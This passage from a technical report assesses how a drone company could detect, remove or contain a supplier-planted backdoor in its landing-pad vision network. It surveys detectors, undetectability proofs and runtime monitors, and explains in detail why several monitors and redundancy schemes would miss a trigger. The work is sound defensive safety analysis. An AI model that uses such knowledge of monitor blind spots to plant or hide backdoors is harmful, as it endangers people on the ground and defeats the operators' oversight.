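Here *p*ₙᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class *i* for blend *n*. The user measures the entropy *H* on clean images, sets a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, and flags any image whose entropy falls below it.

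Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, small photographs of everyday objects and traffic signs, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images each time. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in four of the five combinations of trigger and dataset, and 1.85 per cent in the fifth. These are good results, but the images were no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. STRIP also assumes that the trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture, so it may miss the triggers that don't.

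STRIP also examines images rather than networks, so before the drone enters service it can correctly raise an alarm only if someone gives it an image with the trigger. Gao and colleagues assumed that the attacker would keep those images secret, but the drone company has the altered images in its own training set. If STRIP worked on this network, the company could run it on all 20,000 images. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would flag about 198 clean images along with most of the 200 altered ones, and a person could look through 400 images in about an hour.

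Entropy is hard to use for checking a landing network because the network outputs a position. A network that outputs only coordinates has no class probabilities to calculate entropy from. A detector that distinguishes only "pad" from "background" gives class probabilities, but their entropy can't exceed 1 bit, compared with 5.4 bits for the 43 traffic signs. The backdoor in the reference case also leaves the class correct and changes only the location.

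The company could instead measure how much the estimated position varies across the blends. An unusually steady estimate would be suspicious if the trigger forced the network to output one fixed position. In the reference case, however, the trigger shifts the estimate a set distance from the pad's actual position, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to be unusually steady. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP only on classifiers, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a version adapted to positions would work.

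### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, examines the network itself. For a classifier, software takes some clean images and searches for the smallest alteration that makes the network assign them all to the same wrong class. It repeats the search for each possible target class. A large enough alteration will fool any network, but a backdoor often allows a much smaller one to work, so an unusually small alteration suggests that someone planted a backdoor.

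The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its test teams, which included NIST, trained clean and backdoored networks, kept some secret and scored competing detectors on them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

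The TrojAI work on object detectors is the most relevant to landing. Older reconstruction tools took 50 hours on average to scan one detector, but the competition allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University team wrote a tool, ODSCAN, that took a few hundred seconds. It classified 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, with an average accuracy of 94 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from image classification.

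About half of those detectors had backdoors, surely a far higher share than among real landing networks. If one landing network in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner missed 6 per cent of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of clean ones, it would raise about 64 false alarms for every backdoor it found. A network that passed would have about a one in 16,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 1,000. That reduction is worth a few minutes of computing, provided any backdoor resembles those in the competition.

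Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that clean networks can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers might exploit these "natural Trojans" much as they would planted ones. In object detectors, the Purdue team found natural patches that worked more than half the time. Its reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish the two. The distinction may not matter much to a drone company, since either kind of patch could misdirect a landing.

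### Networks that output numbers

ODSCAN looks for objects that change class, whereas the landing network reports the wrong position for a correctly classified object. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published match. It studies networks that estimate where a person is looking or which way the head is turned. Like a landing network, these take an image and output a few continuous numbers.

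Du and colleagues give two reasons why methods for classifiers work badly on models that output a position. First, a defender can try each of a classifier's classes as the attacker's target, but can't try every position because there are infinitely many. Second, a classifier reports only the highest-scoring class, so a few strongly active neurons can decide the result, whereas every neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to a numerical output.

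Their detector, DRMGuard, therefore searches for a small alteration that makes the outputs for many different images nearly identical, instead of guessing the target. It also looks for similar uniformity inside the network, where triggered images produce much more uniform activity than clean ones. If the alteration it finds is small enough, DRMGuard reports a backdoor. The table shows its results against one type of attack, with ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each dataset.

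| Dataset | Task | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze direction | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze direction | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Biwi Kinect | Head direction | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pandora | Head direction | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These samples are small, so finding ten backdoors out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent. The results also depend on tuning. When the team reduced one setting by a quarter, false alarms on MPIIFaceGaze rose from one in ten to five in ten. But DRMGuard did far better than the alternatives. The team adapted Neural Cleanse, a well-known reconstruction method for classifiers, and across four attacks on that dataset it did worse than chance at telling backdoored networks from clean ones.

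DRMGuard could probably run on a landing network with modest changes, since it needs only the network and a small set of correctly labelled images. The larger problem is that Du and colleagues define the attack as one that makes the network give the same output for every triggered image, whereas in the reference case the output still depends on where the pad is. A developer could search instead for an alteration that shifts every output by the same amount, by minimising the variance of *f*(altered image) − *f*(original image). This seems a natural extension, but it would need its own experiments, preferably with pads seen from several heights.

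### Looking at weights, predictions and training images

Weight analysis examines a network's weights for signs of a backdoor, without searching for a trigger. Engineers train many networks, some with known backdoors, and then train a second program to tell which ones have backdoors from statistics of their weights. The program has to account for the fact that neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does. Once trained, it runs quickly and needs no images.

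Reese and colleagues report that this method worked best on smaller models with a good reference set, and less well as models grew. Nobody publishes a reference set of landing networks, so the company would have to make one. One TrojAI collection for traffic signs contained 288 networks, half of them backdoored. A large manufacturer could train that many landing networks, but the program would learn from backdoors the company had designed itself, and the supplier's might look different.

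*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, based on the finding that planting a backdoor can change how often an object detector predicts each class, even on clean images without the trigger. The method counts the classes among the detector's provisional boxes, before software removes the duplicates, and compares their proportions with those in the training data. Across 288 object detectors and three attacks that disrupt the whole scene, it was right 97 per cent of the time on average, about 27 percentage points better than the best alternative.

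The main figure is somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the networks they were testing. Their method also cannot reveal a backdoor in a network that recognises only landing pads, because pads make up 100 per cent of its predictions with or without a backdoor, so the score is always zero. The method ignores box positions because the team saw no natural standard to compare them with.

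The drone company can also look for altered images in its training set by examining how the trained network responds to them. Activation clustering sorts each class's images by the network's internal activity and looks for a separate group. Spectral signature analysis looks for images that stand out along one direction in that activity. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested each method alone and the two combined. All three approaches failed on a non-medical benchmark at the highest poisoning rate tested, even though the attack worked almost perfectly. The failure of spectral analysis remains unexplained. These methods can still help find suspicious images, but because they can fail without warning, a clean result doesn't prove that the data is sound.

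### How well published results carry over

Detectors tend to do best on networks similar to those used to develop them. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI detectors from one round of image classification on models from other rounds, and many did much worse. A broader analysis found that detectors handled new network designs and datasets fairly well but were very sensitive to other details, including the learning rate, the length of training and the trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that some early methods work when the attacker uses the mechanism they assume and may fail otherwise.

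The wider literature has the same problem. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20 per cent on the more demanding ImageNet. Most papers considered only attacks that change labels, and very few considered an attacker who knew about the defence. When the team repeated the tests with harder images and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

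Abad and colleagues also found that nearly 60 per cent of the defences start from a finished model, while fewer than 5 per cent work only on the data before training. They argue that this focus neglects the stages where a defence could do more. Inspecting a finished model makes sense for a buyer who never sees the data, which is the situation TrojAI was designed for. The drone company has the images, so it can relabel a sample. For the attack in the reference case, this is cheaper than any of these detectors and the results are easier to interpret.

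### What the undetectability theorem covers

Better detectors may not be enough against every attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *f* be an honestly trained classifier and *g* a backdoored one. For every efficient test *A*, the difference

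|Pr[*A*(*g*) reports a backdoor] − Pr[*A*(*f*) reports a backdoor]|

has to be negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and a tester who can only run the classifier and see its answers can't detect it. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A second, stronger result holds even if the tester can examine every weight and all the training data. It applies to one way of training a simple network with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result holds for another simple network under a different assumption.

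The theorem limits what formal verification can do. A sound verifier never certifies a network as robust if a slight change to an image can flip the network's output, so it must reject the backdoored classifier. But if no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a clean one, an efficient verifier must nearly always reject the clean one too, which makes it useless for approving networks of that kind.

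None of this applies directly to the reference case, because the attacker in the theorem controls the training, whereas the drone company trains its own network and the supplier controls only some of the images. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, judging from existing detection methods, backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. The stronger result also doesn't cover the deep networks that landing systems use. These results are more relevant to a company that outsources its training or builds on a ready-made model, as EASA's proposed Issue 03 would cautiously allow.

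*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a formal reason for the difference. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many examples, each correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof, finding no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible to reconstruct.

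The drone company can't use this result straight away, because it has the supplier's images but doesn't know which ones carry the trigger. Anyone who could identify them would already have found the attack. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting or removing a backdoor. The result would be more useful after a suspicious landing, when investigators have photographs of the pad and can collect more examples. It doesn't cover images that an attacker has specially optimised.

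*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) presents a more general theory, which assumes that the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden. The theory does not establish how hard defence is for the networks engineers use.

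### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a company can sometimes remove a backdoor, even an undetectable one, without first detecting it. Their guarantees depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model, which an attacker may have designed.

In a simple case, the correct answer *y*(*x*) is a linear function of the input, so *y*(*x*) = *y*(*x* + *r*) − *y*(*r*) for any *r*. The user picks *r* at random, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead of on *x*, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these two inputs looks random on its own, so it will almost never contain the attacker's trigger. If the model is wrong on a share *e* of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2*e* for any *x*.

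Finding a landing pad has a little of this structure, since shifting the picture by 50 pixels shifts the correct answer by 50 pixels. But the mark that triggers the backdoor shifts with the pad, so it would still be in every shifted picture. There is no obvious way to locate a marked pad by running the network only on random pictures.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest adding random noise to an image many times and averaging the model's answers. If the correct answer varies smoothly with the image, this neutralises any trigger that changes the image much less than the noise does. This might work against a faint pattern, but a painted mark is a large change, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide the edges of the pad too.

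Retraining is more practical, because the drone company could continue training the network on pictures from its own camera without first deciding whether it had a backdoor. Du and colleagues continued training a backdoored gaze network on clean images, which cut the average error on triggered images by 73 per cent. DRMGuard, which also trains on reconstructed triggers, cut it by 79 per cent. Two pruning methods, which remove suspicious neurons and were designed for classifiers, did much worse. One reduced the error by 17 per cent and the other slightly increased it.

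The results don't justify relying on backdoor removal alone. In TrojAI's tests on traffic-sign networks, simple pruning left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean networks to 51 per cent. A more elaborate method cut the attack's success to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or better, but it had been trained on other networks with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. Removal is even harder if the trainer is malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can build a network whose weights don't change at all under the usual form of further training, so that training would leave a backdoor in place.

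A surer option for the company in the reference case is to train a new network from scratch without the supplier's images. If the remaining images are clean, the new network cannot learn the supplier's mark. The company would lose the data it paid for, and perhaps some accuracy in conditions that only the supplier had photographed.

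## Whether monitors and backup systems limit the harm in flight

The company in the reference case may never find out whether its network contains a backdoor. An experienced aircraft designer might reply that it doesn't need to, because designers build aircraft to survive engine failures, frozen sensors and software errors. If the drone can still land safely, or safely abort the landing, when its network is wrong, it makes little difference whether the error came from a dirty lens or a backdoor planted by a supplier.

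### Assuming that the network will fail

Aviation rules give this argument a good deal of support. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for large aeroplanes, tells applicants to assume that any single component will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". No such failure may be catastrophic, which for these aircraft means killing several people and usually destroying the aeroplane. The FAA adds that a single protective technique, such as a backup system or a warning to the crew, is seldom enough.

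The circular doesn't apply to a delivery drone, but the drone's designer could also assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and add whatever the drone needs to survive its errors. Nobody would have to estimate the likelihood of sabotage or guess what the mark looks like. The same work would protect against errors caused by snow and glare, so it is easier to justify than a search for an attacker who may not exist.

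The FAA's rule about single failures prohibits only those that would be catastrophic. A drone with no backup system could therefore comply even if a single failure made it land one metre from its pad on an empty driveway.

Two of the FAA's definitions also matter when there is an attacker. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent. Its definition of an external event covers gusts and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. A designer therefore has to account for landing in a strong crosswind, but can leave out the possibility that someone paints a marking to trigger a backdoor.

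### What runtime monitors notice

A runtime monitor can reject the network's answer during flight and start a fallback, such as climbing away. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types and tested one of each on a runway detector:

- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is where the system is meant to work. Theirs compared position and attitude with the permitted approach, on the assumption that satellite and inertial sensors would supply both.
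- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. Theirs measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network itself is going wrong. Theirs recorded the network's internal activity during correct detections and rejected anything outside that range.

The detector made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary synthetic images. The three monitors together caught just under half of those mistakes. They also rejected the detector's correct output on 31.1 per cent of all the images, so about three alarms in four were false. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

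The team then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. At the heaviest noise setting, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every mistake, but only by rejecting every image. None of the tests included a trigger.

All three monitors would probably fail to flag a marked pad on a clear day. The drone's position is normal, and a small mark barely changes the picture's overall brightness. Engineers fit the third monitor to detections that agree with the labels, which include a backdoored network's detections on the supplier's altered images. The monitor would therefore record the backdoor's activity as normal. The company could avoid this by fitting the monitor only to pictures from its own camera, though the activity on marked pads would still have to differ enough from normal activity.

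### Confident and consistent, but wrong

Other monitors check the network's output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks that output the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation *σ* for it. A large *σ* means the rest of the system should not trust that corner's position.

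They added a consistency check from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals to find a faulty one. Software works out which aircraft pose best fits the four reported corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. It divides each difference between the reported and calculated coordinates by its *σ*, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large, the software rejects the image. The check is possible because four corners supply eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers needed to define a pose.

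The team used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. To imitate a failure, they moved the reported far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the check clearly separated these outputs from normal ones. They altered the outputs directly and tested no images with triggers.

Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. With a backdoor, training itself can produce that confidence. For one coordinate with an error *e* against its label, the network learns to minimise

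*e*² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

which is smallest when *σ* equals the size of *e*. If the network has learned the supplier's shifted labels to within a pixel, it will report a *σ* of about one pixel on marked pads, where its true error is 100 pixels.

The consistency check would miss this error too. If the camera points straight down and the network moves all four corners of a flat pad 100 pixels to the side, the result is exactly what the drone would see from a different position, so a pose exists that fits perfectly. For a drone 10 metres up, that position is one metre away. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect errors that are perfectly correlated across every corner. A backdoor that displaced only one corner would be much easier to catch.

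### Monitoring the network's internal features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same Stanford laboratory, breaks a runway network's internal activity into 512 recurring features. This sparse decomposition describes each patch of the image with no more than eight features. The researchers counted features as content if they were about equally common in images from four sources, and counted the rest as style. Content features tended to respond to things like runway edges and threshold markings, and style features to things like the colours of one satellite provider. The network placed about 82 per cent of its weight on content.

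Their monitor accepts an image if enough of the expected features are present. Using 34 features, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The test was easy because it compared crops that contained the runway with crops that left out all four of its corners, and it again included no triggers.

A landing pad with the mark on it should still show the expected features. The monitor's features can also only raise an image's score, so a feature that responded to the mark could not cause a rejection by itself, though it might displace one of the eight features.

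The decomposition could be more useful on the ground than in flight. If only one supplier's images contain the mark, a feature that responds to it should look like style, and an engineer could ask why the network relies on it. This would work only if the company compared suppliers and the decomposition gave such a rare mark its own feature. The team notes that its method would mistake an artefact common to all four sources for content.

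The study also happens to show how readily a landing network responds to a small visual cue. At airports with parallel runways, the team painted a coloured block over about a thousandth of the image to mark which runway the network should find. This cue was legitimate and openly used, but a network could presumably learn to respond to a hidden one in the same way.

### Monitors tested on planted backdoors

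The closest published test of monitors against backdoor triggers involves robot arms. *TMT* covers three backdoors in models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One backdoor redirected the arm to a goal the attacker chose through ordinary-looking actions, much as the drone in the reference case would make a smooth approach to the wrong spot.

*TMT* (2026) reports results for five general monitors designed to detect anomalies or failures. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, they scored between 0.14 and 0.63 against the redirecting backdoor, on the same scale as above. One caught every case of a different backdoor, which disrupted the arm's movements. When fitted on clean runs of all the tasks, the five scored between 0.73 and 0.99 against the redirecting backdoor. A purpose-built detector caught 83 per cent of redirected runs on unfamiliar tasks and raised false alarms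 on 9 per cent of clean ones.

Results were better on a real robot arm, where three of the five general monitors caught every redirected run on two unfamiliar tasks, and one of the three raised no false alarms. The test had only 30 runs per task. The researchers left out STRIP, the image-blending check, because it had to run the model too many times for each camera image.

It is hard to say which of these results would apply to a landing drone. A delivery drone repeats one task, which should help a monitor, but every customer's driveway is different.

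### Safety nets

A safety net gives a much stronger guarantee, but for a different kind of problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified collision-avoidance systems that advise a pilot to turn, climb or descend. A table already gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs, but it needs too much memory for current avionics. The team trained small networks to imitate the table, checked them against every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

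Each of the 40 networks for turning had 53,792 possible inputs, and each of the nine for climbing and descending had 4,053,465. On average, the turning networks were right on 99.65 per cent of their inputs and the climbing and descending networks on 97.77 per cent. The stored answers covered the rest. In flight, software rounds the real situation to the nearest point that the team has checked.

The team did not test deliberate triggers, but a backdoor could not stay hidden in such a system. If someone had altered the training data, the sweep would find every resulting error and store the correct answer in its place, provided the reference table was accurate.

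The drone company can't build a safety net for its landing network because there is no table of correct answers for every picture a camera might take. It could build one for a small learned component that takes only a few numbers, such as height and speed, but that component would still receive the wrong pad position from the landing network.

### Independent measurements

A check on a camera works better if it doesn't use the camera's image. The table assumes the backdoor moves the aiming point one metre sideways on level ground.

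| Independent source | Errors it would expose | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | A wrong height, for instance because the network reports the pad as too small | The one-metre shift, since the height is the same |
| Ordinary satellite position and a surveyed pad | A shift of many metres | Most shifts of one metre |
| Satellite position corrected by a ground station, and a surveyed pad | The one-metre shift | A mistake in the survey |
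| Map of the area | A pad reported in the road or on a roof | Another spot on the same driveway |

The altimeter can be used to check the network's output because the pad's width in the image also gives a height. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a pad 2 metres wide that looks 200 pixels wide must be 10 metres below. If the network reported a width of 150 pixels, the implied height would be 13.3 metres, but the altimeter would still read 10. This check would miss a backdoor that only moves the box sideways, because the width would stay the same.

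Whether a check against satellite positioning detects a shift depends on its accuracy. Suppose the camera and satellite positions normally differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres in each direction. A limit of 3.9 metres would then cause a false alarm in about 1 per cent of checks. A one-metre shift would exceed that limit in only about 3 per cent of checks, and a five-metre shift in about 77 per cent. If corrections reduced the standard deviation to 5 centimetres, the limit could be 13 centimetres, and the check would detect the one-metre shift every time.

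A drone with a position that accurate still needs a landing network, usually because customers move their pads or buildings block satellite signals. In both cases, the check becomes weaker just when the drone relies most on its camera. The company could have the drone record where it found each pad and flag any sudden change. That would expose a mark added after the first visit, but not one that was already there.

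Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which makes an independent visual check difficult. This is a serious problem for runways, which a camera has to recognise as they are. But a delivery company can choose what its pads look like, so it could print a coded pattern on each one and use conventional software, which needs no training data, to read the pattern and calculate the pad's position. A mark beside the pattern would not affect the calculation, and if a mark covered the pattern, the drone could refuse to land. This is probably the most practical independent check for catching a one-metre error, although customers would have to keep their pads clean.

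### Two networks with the same training data

The company could instead add a second network and reject any landing where the two disagree, as the runway sign classifier does. Dissimilar redundancy of this kind uses different designs so that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If each network fails on one landing in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to fail together once in a million. But the general rule is

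*P*(both fail) = *P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the simple product is correct only if the first failure says nothing about the second. If both networks learned from the supplier's images, a marked pad can fool them both. Suppose one landing in 10,000 is at a marked pad. Both networks then fail together about once in 10,000 landings, a hundred times as often as the simple product suggests, and because they agree, the monitor treats the wrong answer as confirmed.

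Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Using different network designs doesn't prevent it if the cause is in the data. All three landing studies described above used the public LARD runway images or their successor, LARD 2.0, which makes their results comparable. Bougacha and colleagues label LARD 2.0 automatically from databases of runway corners, with a separate database for each image source. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with these databases, but a wrong entry would shift the labels for that runway in every image from that source. Teams working independently could then train the same error into different networks.

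Buying the second network's images from another supplier would help, since the attacker would then have to get the same mark into both collections, but the company couldn't reliably measure the benefit. Motor failure rates are based on many motors failing for physical reasons that change little from year to year. An attacker, however, can wait, choose the pad, try again, and learn from the company's publicity which systems it uses. At the marked pad, the chance of failure may be close to one whatever the average is.

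Existing practice offers a way to address this through the FAA's definition of a single failure. If the company can't show that its two networks fail independently, an assessor who applied the definition would treat them as one component and assume both are wrong. The company would then need a backup that didn't depend on the same images. But this works only if someone recognises shared training data as a common cause.

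### Going around, diverting and handing over

After a monitor raises an alarm, the drone can climb and try again, fly to another pad, return to base or ask a remote pilot for help. Trying again is a good response to a gust, but a mark on the pad that triggers a backdoor will still be there on the second approach. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that runtime monitoring flags a backdoor without removing it. Every drone with the same network will therefore have the same trouble at that pad.

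A backdoor can also cause harm by triggering the fallback. If it makes a safe pad look unsafe, as in Ahmari and colleagues' example, the drone will keep rejecting it, and independent sensors will do little to correct the error. A satellite receiver can confirm where the pad is, but it can't confirm that no child is standing on it, so a careful designer would not let it overrule the camera. Each rejection uses battery power, and if someone marks many pads in one neighbourhood, several drones may head for the same alternative. The company can limit the damage by allowing only one or two attempts and keeping enough energy in reserve to get home, although the customer would still not get the parcel.

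A remote pilot watching the video might catch an error that the monitors miss, but would have only seconds to act. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 aircraft, the most the FAA allows for Wing's delivery drone. If each makes four landings an hour at random times and the last 10 metres take 20 seconds, more than half of the landings will overlap another. The pilot would need an alarm to know which video to watch, and in the reference case the alarm may never sound.

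### What a limit on assurance level achieves

EASA and the draft industry standard both limit learned components to level C or below, which reduces the harm from a backdoor even if no one finds it. A company that wants to use a level C network has to ensure that the network's failure alone can cause no more than "major" harm. It might use a lighter drone, keep it away from crowds, lower parcels on a line or add an independent position check. If the company has judged the severity correctly, the same limit applies to a failure that an attacker causes.

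Assessors usually judge the severity of a failure one flight at a time, but a backdoor is present in every drone that carries the network. Someone who marked 50 pads overnight could cause 50 bad landings the next morning. Each landing might be no worse than "major", and the safety assessment would then have described each one correctly without accounting for all 50 together.

The ceiling also becomes less reliable when designers combine components. The industry's guidelines for aircraft systems allow two independent components at level C to share a function that would otherwise need one at level B, and a company might try to use two landing networks this way. EASA's concept paper doesn't allow this reduction inside a single machine-learning constituent. For two separate constituents, the company would have to show that they were independent, including that no supplier's images had gone into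 both.
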